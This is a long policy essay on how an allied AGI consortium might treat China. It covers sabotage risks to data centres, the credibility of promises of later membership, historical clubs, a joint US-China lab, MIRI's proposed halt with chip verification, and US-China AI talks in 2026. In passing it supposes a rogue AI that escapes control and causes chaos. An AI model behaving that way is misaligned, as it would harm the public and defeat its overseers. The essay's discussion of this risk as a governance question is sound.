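MacAskill's plan would spread the project's data centres over several countries. If an attacker had an 80% chance of disabling each of five sites, and the attempts were independent, it would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of disabling all five. The later version of the RAND paper recommends this kind of dispersal. But a cyberattack might spread through software that all the sites shared, and losing one site might interrupt a training run that used all of them.

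Data centres in Japan and South Korea would also be easier to hit than those in Texas because they would be much closer to China, and an attacker might think that bombing a smaller ally was less likely to start a nuclear war. Iran struck American companies in the Gulf, which was within range of its weapons. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for treating investment in data centres there as a test of loyalty and then using them for military work. Allied voters might ask whether hosting the consortium would expose them to the same danger. The founders could reduce that risk by keeping military computing out of the shared data centres, though rivals would want proof that they had done so.

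An attack on the project could draw in several countries at once, but their alliances add less deterrence than they seem to. Five of the nine founding countries Forethought proposes belong to NATO, and Japan, South Korea and Australia have defence treaties with the United States. The United States suspended its defence obligations to the remaining founder, New Zealand, in 1986. Taiwan, the most exposed part of the supply chain, would not be a founder and has no defence treaty with the United States.

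Existing treaties are also least clear about the most likely attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear American posture against theft and sabotage of AI a significant gap, and proposes committing to specific responses such as sanctions. Consortium members would have to agree on those responses. They would also need a shared way to identify the attacker, because a government that expects not to be identified has little reason to fear punishment.

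Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence, and a project that announced it would build superintelligence and forbid others to do so would be making such a bid. They are mainly concerned with a US government project in the desert and mention an international version only in passing, but a project in which the United States held most of the votes would look similar to Beijing. Mueller is more hopeful, and suggests that even a multinational body without China might reassure Beijing if the allies seemed likely to moderate American behaviour. The allies would need real power over Washington to do that. A veto for the founders, which Forethought's draft treaty omits, could therefore help to prevent an attack as well as protect the allies.

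The form of the consortium affects both the reason to attack and the chance of success.

| Form | Reason for an excluded power to attack | Difficulty of stopping development |
|---|---|---|
| US government project | Strong, because one rival would control the result | Moderate, if most work is at a few sites |
| Joint project with a monopoly | Strong, unless the allies can restrain Washington | Higher, with sites in several countries |
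| Coordinating coalition of companies | Weaker, because nobody claims a monopoly | Highest, with many companies and sites |

A coordinating coalition is therefore the safest form by this measure, though it would still frighten China if the members' companies were close to superintelligence. It would also leave those companies racing one another.

If a joint project paused for six months to make a powerful system safe, its rivals would have six more months to attack, and they would know the project was close to its goal. They might wait if they could confirm that work had really stopped. *Demonstrating Restraint (2026)* argues that the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by making rivals more confident that it would not use AI to trample them. Admitting inspectors from an excluded power could help build that confidence, even if that power had no vote in the project.

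The founders could go further and give China one of the project's kill switches, which MacAskill would give only to founding members. China could then stop a training run it feared without a cyberattack or missile strike. But it could also stop runs just to catch up, so the founders would probably agree only if they received a similar switch for China's largest data centres.

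## Can a promise to admit rivals later be believed?

The founders of a consortium would have good reason to promise China later membership, because the promise might persuade China not to race or attack. They would have less reason to keep the promise once the project was far ahead, because China could no longer threaten to overtake it, and Chinese money and researchers would add little. Admitting China would still reduce the founders' share of votes and profits. Chinese leaders can foresee this, so they would discount the promise from the start.

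The founders' incentives could change greatly as the project's shares rise in value. Forethought's draft treaty would put 23% of the shares on sale. If China bought them all before AGI, the founders would gain $230 billion towards a risky $1 trillion training run. If the project then built AGI and became worth, say, $50 trillion, those shares would be worth $11.5 trillion. Founders who had promised to sell at the old price would give up over $11 trillion by keeping their word. The draft sets no price for later sales, so the founders could also technically keep the promise while charging far more.

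A promise of money is easier to believe than a promise of votes. Forethought notes in its study of Intelsat that agreement is easier when a small fraction of the benefits is worth an enormous amount. Founders whose economies were growing explosively might hardly notice a payment of 1%, but any share of the vote that China gained would have to come from other members.

### Admission by default

Most international bodies admit an applicant only if the members approve. The World Trade Organization's rules, for example, require two-thirds of members to approve a new one, though in practice the members look for consensus. Forethought's draft would instead admit any country willing to invest and follow the rules unless two-thirds of the members voted to refuse it.

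This rule favours China more than it appears to. If other countries had bought all the shares on sale, the nine founders would hold 67% of the votes and need 66.7% to keep China out. If the outside shareholders wanted China in, any founding ally with more than a third of a percentage point of the votes could admit it by refusing to vote with Washington.

But the United States could get round the rule on admission. Before other countries had bought any shares, it would hold about 67.5% of the votes and could refuse China on its own. Countries would join by buying shares, and the draft doesn't list the timing of share sales as a major decision, so the United States could apparently delay them by simple majority. It could also use its majority to set a rule that China would never accept. And two-thirds of the votes would be enough to amend the treaty, including the rule on admission.

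The founders could close most of these gaps by reserving a block of shares for China at a price fixed in advance and requiring a unanimous vote to change that clause. If a member broke the clause, the others would have to enforce it. They could refuse to supply that member with chips or staff, but a member that already had superintelligence might need neither.

### Terms that expire

The draft's interim terms would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when the project had reached AGI. The draft doesn't specify who would choose the experts, or what would happen if the members missed the deadline. Presumably the interim terms would continue, which would suit the United States.

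MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) explain why they want a time limit in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, also published by Forethought. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build it might in effect become a world government, because it might be able to disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a rival system. Designing a good world government is very hard, so they would put off setting the permanent terms until people had thought about them for longer, with help from AI.

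This is a sensible reason to avoid fixing the project's constitution too early, but it should not reassure China much. On their account, the project could settle the balance of power well before the five years were up, and could then choose whether to share that power. Expiry would also reopen the terms that protected China. A better treaty would make those terms permanent and let only the voting shares expire. It could also set a default in case the talks failed, such as an automatic fall in the American share to 40%.

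The United States has accepted such a cut before. Intelsat's founding terms, which gave Washington 60.1% of the votes, were also interim and committed members to renegotiate them. Talks opened in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT.

However, all the parties to the interim agreement expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in the later talks. The American lead in AI might grow instead, and Forethought accepts that this could make the United States less willing to trade away its later influence.

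### Who would enforce the promises?

**Published admission criteria** would help most before AGI. If the founders rejected an applicant that clearly met them, other governments would notice and might demand firmer terms for themselves. Later, a member with superintelligence could ignore their complaints.

**Benefits delivered from the first day** need less enforcement, because China would keep whatever it had already received. Chips delivered in 2027 would still run in 2032. Under the draft, states in good standing would also receive a fair share of "newly-valuable resources", a phrase that might cover resources in space. But these benefits could stop if China lost its good standing. The draft requires a two-thirds vote on good standing but doesn't say whether the vote is needed to grant that status or to remove it. If China needed two-thirds support to keep it, the United States could end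 the benefits by itself.

**The promise to respect sovereignty** probably matters more to China than money. MacAskill and Hadshar want outsiders to have credible reassurance on this, since frightened governments might otherwise steal the model weights, take shortcuts on safety or bomb data centres. They do not explain how to make it credible. China's nuclear weapons now protect its sovereignty. If they still did after AGI, as Fearon expects, China would need the promise less. If the weapons no longer protected China, no other state could punish the founders for breaking the promise.

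The AI itself might then be the only enforcer left. The founders could train it to refuse to help any member attack or subvert another state. China, like the smaller founders, would want its own experts to check the training, and would still have to worry that the project might retrain the model later.

**Physical control** would give China an assurance it could test itself. If the project could decrypt its model only with a part of the key held in Beijing, Chinese engineers could withhold that part and see whether the model still loaded. If a data centre in China ran the project's models, China could check every day whether it still had access. The draft offers neither to non-founders. Both would lose their value if another member secretly kept an unencrypted copy of the weights, so China would also need inspectors.

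### Regime or conduct

Founders could judge an applicant by its system of government or by what it does. A rule that all members must be democracies would keep China out as long as the Communist Party ruled alone. Amodei's condition that later members reject AI-powered repression is milder, but a party that relies on surveillance to stay in power might see it as much the same demand.

Forethought's conditions for good standing are about how a country behaves. China could keep to the training limit, and inspectors could verify that. But the ban on "cyber attacks or other aggressive action" against members is so broad that the founders could nearly always find a breach. American officials regularly accuse Chinese state hackers of breaking into American networks, and both countries will presumably keep spying.

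For the test to be fair, the treaty would have to distinguish spying from attacks that cause damage, ignore what a country did before it signed, and let someone other than the founders judge the evidence.

The draft also doesn't make membership depend on regime type. But MacAskill and Hadshar would be reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. China could therefore qualify for membership under conduct rules and still have no way to gain an equal say.

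### The International Space Station

The United States and Russia agreed in September 1993 to build a space station together, and that December the existing partners invited Russia to join them. Russia was ahead in this field, with its station Mir already in orbit, while the United States had not operated one since the 1970s. But Russia's space industry badly needed money. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station* reported that Washington would pay Russia $400 million over four years, and that building on Mir could save up to two years. In return, Russia promised not to sell missile technology to developing countries for military use, which included cancelling a $400 million order from India, according to The Independent.

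Russia also helped save the station in Congress. In June 1993 the House approved money for it by a single vote, 216 to 215. A year later, with Russia as a partner, the margin was over a hundred. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) quotes Leon Fuerth, an architect of the invitation, who wanted a "partnership among equals, one of whom was in trouble". The station came to rely on Russian engines to hold its orbit and on American solar panels for much of its power, so neither side could easily push the other out. The partnership survived even Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

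China expressed interest in joining the International Space Station in October 2007. It had flown two crewed missions but had no station of its own, and earlier that year it had alarmed other governments by destroying a satellite in a weapons test. According to *Did Exclusion Ignite China's Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology?* (Hung, 2022), the European Space Agency approved the request in 2010. In 2011 the US Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from working bilaterally with China unless NASA certifies that no sensitive technology will leak. The partners had just finished assembling the station, so they no longer needed another country's hardware. Congress has kept the ban since then.

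China launched the first part of its own space station, Tiangong, in 2021. *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025) presents two sides of a debate about the ban. Hart, a space industry executive, argues that exclusion strengthened China's resolve to build a station. Hung points out that China had planned one since 1992, so exclusion cannot have started the effort, just as it did not start BeiDou. Cheng would keep the ban until China's behaviour changes. Under that approach, Congress decides how much change is enough and can put off the decision every year.

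### Export-control clubs

COCOM, the Cold War export-control committee, closed in March 1994. Its members wanted a successor that would include some of the countries it had targeted. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006) reports that the United States opposed Russia's entry because Russia sold arms to Iran, while other members refused to start without Russia. Russia was a leading arms exporter, so no other country could offer the same restraint. In June 1995 it promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran, and in December it helped found the new body, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

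Russia joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, which was much weaker than COCOM. Any COCOM member could veto another's exports, but each Wassenaar government decides for itself what to export. Russia then broke its 1995 promise not to trade arms with Iran. *Russia to Bow Out of 1995 Deal Banning Arms Trade With Iran* (Boese, 2000) reported that Russia sold Iran about $200 million in weapons between 1996 and 1999, and gave notice that it would withdraw from the pledge in December 2000.

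Russia still kept its seat in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus, and according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, it has used its veto to block additions to the list of controlled goods. In 2024 some members began to adopt controls on critical technologies outside the arrangement, which CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* calls an early step towards a new regime. The founders of an AI consortium could conclude that they should never give a late entrant a veto, while China could conclude that the founders might admit it and then make the important decisions elsewhere.

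China had less success with the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restricts missile exports. By 2002 China's control list was almost identical to the group's, and in 2004 it applied to join. The members could not agree, and a US official told Arms Control Today, "They're not there yet." The members declined to take up the question the following year because they doubted that China enforced its new rules (Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls*). The objection was serious, since the United States had repeatedly penalised Chinese companies for helping Iran's missile programme.

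But a better record might not have been enough. Zaborsky wrote in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* (2004) that the group had replaced fairly standard criteria with bargaining over political and commercial favours. Joining did not guarantee the expected benefits either. Brazil joined hoping to get space technology, but Washington then pressed it to curb its rocket programme. More than twenty years later, China is still outside the group, and SIPRI says China's interest has declined.

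The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China in May 2004, even though critics raised similar doubts about its exports. China planned to spend up to $35 billion on 30 nuclear reactors over the next decade, and American companies wanted some of the work. This commercial interest probably helped China's case, though Washington may also have worried more about China's missile sales. After joining, China insisted on building two reactors in Pakistan that the group's rules would have forbidden, arguing that it had announced them three weeks before it became a member.

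### The WTO and the G8

China applied to rejoin the world trading system in 1986 and entered the WTO in December 2001. China's economy was then about an eighth the size of the US economy. China offered lower tariffs and access to a market of 1.3 billion people, and the United States had to make few new trade concessions in return.

China also accepted a clause that made it easier for other members to put duties on cheap Chinese goods. Part of it expired after 15 years, in December 2016, and China expected the other members to treat it as a market economy from then on. The United States and the EU refused. China brought a case against the EU but let it lapse in 2020. By then the United States had blocked so many appointments to the WTO's appeals body that the body could no longer hear cases. China had a legal right to membership, a written expiry date and a court, but it still did not get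 what it thought the founders had promised.

Russia joined the G7's summits in stages during the 1990s, and the group became the G8 in 1998. Russia's economy was smaller than any other member's, but Western leaders wanted to support President Yeltsin and make NATO's expansion easier for Russia to accept. The G8 had no treaty to protect Russia's place, and in March 2014 the other seven members suspended Russia within a week of its annexation of Crimea.

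### What the applicants had to offer

| Applicant and club | What it offered | How far behind it was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, space station, 1993 | Experience, hardware and limits on missile sales | Ahead in space stations, but short of money | Full partner |
| Russia, Wassenaar, 1995 | Restraint by a leading arms exporter | Strong in weapons, with a weak economy | Founding member |
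| Russia, G8, 1998 | Political cooperation after the Cold War | Smallest economy in the group | Member until 2014 |
| China, WTO, 2001 | Access to its market | Economy an eighth of the American one | Member, with disputed terms |
| China, Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2004 | Reactor orders and limits on exports | Already a nuclear power | Member |
| China, missile regime, 2004 | Limits on missile sales | Already had long-range missiles | Not admitted |
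| China, space station, 2007 | Money and a new crewed programme | No station of its own | Not admitted; built its own |

The members let in both weak and strong applicants, so how far an applicant lagged behind them does not explain who was admitted. Whenever they admitted an applicant, they wanted something from it at the time. China had something to offer the missile regime, but the members doubted that it would deliver, and the United States could punish Chinese exporters without admitting China.

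An AI consortium would have to honour an old promise to a rival it no longer needed, which none of these clubs had to do. Before AGI, China could offer its minerals, its market and a limit on its own training runs that inspectors could check. After superintelligence, the founders might be able to replace the minerals, do without the market and enforce the limit themselves.

Chinese leaders would therefore be wise to give little weight to votes promised for after AGI, and to ask instead for shares, chips and inspection rights while the founders still want China's restraint. The founders could make their offer more believable by delivering the first of these within months of China's first inspection. This would also let them test early whether China kept its side of the deal.

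## Would it be better to start with China at the table?

An allied consortium would ask China to trust an offer of later membership that the founders could withdraw. Some writers would avoid this problem by including China from the start, while Washington still has reason to want China's agreement. Their proposals include a laboratory owned by the United States and China, a joint halt to dangerous development, and a body open to every state.

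### A laboratory for two countries

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the United States and China should jointly own the world's best AI laboratory. They fear that whichever country fell behind in a race would attack the leader. The superpowers eased a similar fear by cutting their nuclear arsenals, which also freed money for housing and health care. Goldstein and Salib think governments will not give up frontier AI in the same way, because the models that would help an army would also speed up science and cure diseases. But a model costs almost nothing to copy, so the leader could let the other country catch up at once by sharing its best one.

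A promise to share would not be enough, since either country could keep a better model secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose making the shared laboratory so good that no secret one could beat it. The two governments would merge a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and give the merged laboratory more compute than any competitor. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also divide the compute for running models about equally, because a country with far fewer chips could run far fewer copies of the model.

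If China joined at the start, it would hold the model and the machines from then on and would not depend on a promise of later admission. But by the Oxford blueprint's figures for October 2025, an equal division of computing power would require the United States to hand over the equivalent of 424,000 H100s, nearly 40% of its total, or let China add 848,000. These figures include chips used for training, so they are only a rough guide.

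The plan might also make cheating easier. Each country would receive the base model and could secretly train it further on its own chips, so the laboratory might have to stay ahead of two hidden projects built on its own work. The Chinese version would also strengthen a government that relies on surveillance, which is what Amodei and Aschenbrenner most want to prevent. America's allies would complain too, because they would still be supplying memory and chipmaking tools to a project that two other countries controlled.

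### A halt led by the two powers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, wants the United States and China to stop racing to build superintelligence, rather than agree to share its benefits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that governments should postpone its development until somebody does, perhaps for decades.

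An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could add other states with particular leverage over AI. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023, and would require approval for and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would have exceeded the limit. People could keep using existing models.

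The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Forethought's treaty has no such ban, so better algorithms would make its training limit ineffective within a few years. But research is harder to detect than a data centre, so Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

To enforce the training limit, governments would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections. They would move those chips to monitored sites and track new chips from the factory onward. The search would have to be thorough. Suppose China had hidden 140,000 chips, the number CNAS thinks smugglers brought in during 2024, and each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The table shows how long the chips that inspectors missed would need for a training run of 10²⁶ operations,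 which is more than it took to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

| Share of hidden chips found | Chips left | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140,000 | 3 weeks |
| 90% | 14,000 | 7 months |
| 99% | 1,400 | 5.7 years |

An imperfect search could therefore be good enough if the research ban held. If the ban failed and algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, a cheat with 1,400 chips could wait 15 months for better methods and still match that run in under two years.

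Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and everyone would lose the benefits of more capable AI. The agreement would also open some paths to authoritarian control, though they think it would open fewer than the present course. They accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Those who would start with allies reply that Washington would be giving up its lead, its main source of leverage, before it knew whether China would comply. Scher and colleagues think the lead is worth less. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up, so the halt would have to cover other countries too. They expect that most would join under the influence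 of the two powers and that sanctions could persuade others. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a project that refused to stop. Other countries might then fear the two powers much as China would fear an allied consortium.

A deal between the United States and China would involve two governments, while the allied plan would involve nine, so Forethought's point that small groups agree faster does not support the allied plan. The allies' advantage is that they already share secrets and would find it easier to believe one another.

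### A body open to everyone

Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, would go further and include every state. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) replies to Amodei's plan from the same month. Ryan thinks governance must reach as far as the danger does, because an engineered virus or an AI that escaped control would harm members and non-members alike. A closed coalition also could not verify what happened in countries it had excluded, and it would struggle to get governments to obey rules they had no part in writing.

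America's November rule on rented chips supports the point about verification. The rule will be much easier to enforce if governments such as those of Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil help, and none of these three countries belongs to Pax Silica.

Ryan proposes that the UN General Assembly begin work on verification before the next big jump in AI ability. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards. A body with broad membership would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. He concedes that inspection is politically difficult, noting that in 2001 the United States abandoned a decade of work on biological weapons inspections. He concludes that governments should start designing inspections early.

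His main precedents are the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which he says were built for rivals as well as friends, but their history is more mixed. In 1955 the United States and seven friendly countries drafted the IAEA's statute among themselves. They brought in the Soviet Union, India and two others in early 1956, and a conference of 81 states approved the text that October. The People's Republic of China joined the agency only in 1984 and the treaty in 1992. Forethought's plan would admit China only after the founders had settled the rules, whereas the IAEA's founders let their main rival help rewrite the draft before it was final.

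The nuclear treaty also obliges only the states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. A body for frontier AI would have to inspect the countries leading in AI, which have the most to hide and are best able to refuse. The General Assembly cannot bind them, and the United States and China could each veto action in the Security Council. Washington has also rejected global governance of AI outright. Ryan's body could still agree on testing standards and give poorer countries a say, but it probably could not stop a training run in California or Hangzhou.

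### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments had held one official meeting on AI before, in Geneva in May 2024, with no follow-up session. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the meeting mainly as a way to steady relations, while the Americans wanted to discuss security risks.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent, who led the US side, did not sound hopeful about slowing development. On 8 September he said "We can't pause" because China would not.

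The leaders met again in Washington later that month, and this time both governments published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. The governments set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next session in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also promised to work faster on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

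The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, but the Chinese text says "AI". More seriously, neither side has made clear which incidents it would report, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Without an agreed threshold, each government is free to stay silent when reporting would be awkward. For example, if a Chinese company's AI agents accidentally broke into an American bank, Beijing might have to admit the fault to its main rival within hours.

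In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to a Reuters account carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC News that guardrails "at a minimal level" would be good. Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters.

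The main result came out the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any" military decision and that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. A drone that picked its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. A week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). In November 2024, by contrast, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written summaries.

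| Subject | In writing | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Both governments' texts of September | That it will cover testing before release |
| Incident channel | Both governments' texts of September | That it will carry alerts about "serious" incidents |
| Military decisions | Apparently nothing | Bessent's two versions of the rule |
| Guardrails on development | Nothing | Trump's approval of a minimal level |

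None of this limits what either country may build. It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November session separately from the leaders' meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but unsettled tariff cuts and the expiring trade truce may take up much of their time. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’: sources* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as an occasion for the two leaders to meet. That is a poor sign for hopes that the G20 will become a wider forum on AI.

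### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by AI company employees in July 2026, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. This goes further than an incident channel, but the signatories asked only for the means to slow down if necessary, not for a pause. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki and senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta.

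The letter's signatories disagreed about what they had signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects some of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the tools before the government stepped in. The letter is good evidence that people developing frontier AI are worried, but it does not show that they favour a particular treaty.

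The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tested the letter's claims in a 2026 report. It found real evidence that companies are automating AI research quickly. The length of software task that models can complete has doubled about every seven months, and the research group METR projects in a simple forecast that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP found less evidence that this automation was already speeding up progress. Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August.

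IFP would make pacing conditional. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed one of those thresholds, the government would encourage them to move staff and compute into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. Progress could still be much faster than it is today.

Its 23 recommendations combine the two routes. Seven would extend the American lead, for instance through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools, better protection of model weights and more electricity. Under two others, Washington would use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them, and countries with national AI institutes would work together on the same problems. IFP believes the lead would give the United States time and leverage for such talks.

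### Does denying chips spoil the talks?

Chip controls have irritated China but have not so far kept it away from talks on AI. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, Beijing protested against American restrictions on its AI industry, SecurityWeek reported. That protest may not explain why the talks stalled. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the make-up of the delegations. They want senior officials to bring technical experts and would keep export controls off the agenda.

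A harder test came in November 2026, when ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the 15th and the new American rule on rented chips took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The meeting went ahead and, by Bessent's account, produced its agreement on military decisions. But China gave up little by agreeing. Its willingness to discuss incidents while Washington restricts its access to chips does not mean it would accept a training limit under the same restrictions.

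Disputes over Taiwan have damaged talks between the United States and China more than disputes over chips have. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a regular, narrow dialogue on AI incidents, partly modelled on the two countries' maritime safety talks. China cancelled those talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A consortium that made Taiwan a founder might therefore harm talks with China more than another round of chip controls would.

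China has hinted at its own conditions through state television, which said before the September talks that the two sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and that American rules must also bind American companies. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the United States has already largely met the second condition, because it restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not Chinese open-weight ones. The first condition is harder to meet because Washington justifies its chip controls as security, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold back its economy. Controls broad enough to affect ordinary businesses make Beijing's view easier to believe.

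The same think tank sees a selfish reason for China to negotiate. A rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten Communist Party rule, and the Party probably worries more about an American company rushing out a model than about its own developers. But each side suspects the other. In September Trump called fears of AI catastrophe a conspiracy to help China, and Chinese state media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering to help the United States.

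Chinese specialists seem to expect modest results. One expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow work such as joint exercises and exchanges on safety testing. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, would begin with the risk that non-state groups use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The American and Chinese governments could work on that risk while competing over chips.

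A deal that limited training would be harder to combine with denying China chips, because inspectors could track chips that China bought openly from Nvidia, but smuggled chips and those from Huawei's suppliers would be much harder to count. Tighter controls leave China with fewer chips but make a larger share of them hard to trace. Washington could ease this problem by offering legal, monitored chips in return for inspections, through the small early exchanges that Jervis's work suggests. If Washington intends to keep its controls whatever China does, they give it time but very little leverage.

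### Where the two camps disagree

**The length of the American lead** matters because negotiations are slow. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011, about 21 months after talks opened in spring 2009, even though the two countries had been inspecting each other's missiles since 1988. If an AI treaty took as long, an American lead of 6–12 months would run out well before it took effect. People who expect the lead to reach two years can more reasonably build it first and bargain afterwards, but even they would need to open talks long before they wanted a treaty in effect.

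Differing estimates of how likely loss of control is explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. Someone who puts the risk at 2% can gain at most two percentage points of safety from a halt, and might reasonably worry more about Chinese power. But Scher and colleagues note that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, about as high as the experts they cite in favour of a halt. He differs from them mainly over how much time safety requires. A lead over China might provide the year or two he thinks is needed, but could not provide the decades they think are needed.

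Amodei has also moved closer to the other camp. In September 2026 he argued that regulating frontier AI would require cooperation with China, though he still wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power.

**How verifiable a deal would be** is the easiest of these disagreements to test. Washington can give up some of its lead without relying on trust if inspectors can find nearly all hidden chips and tell training from ordinary use. Otherwise, an agreement would reward whichever side cheated. IFP wants the US government and industry to build a data centre designed for full verification. American engineers could try to hide a banned training run there from inspectors, then invite Chinese engineers to try the same. Neither government would have to give up any chips to take part.
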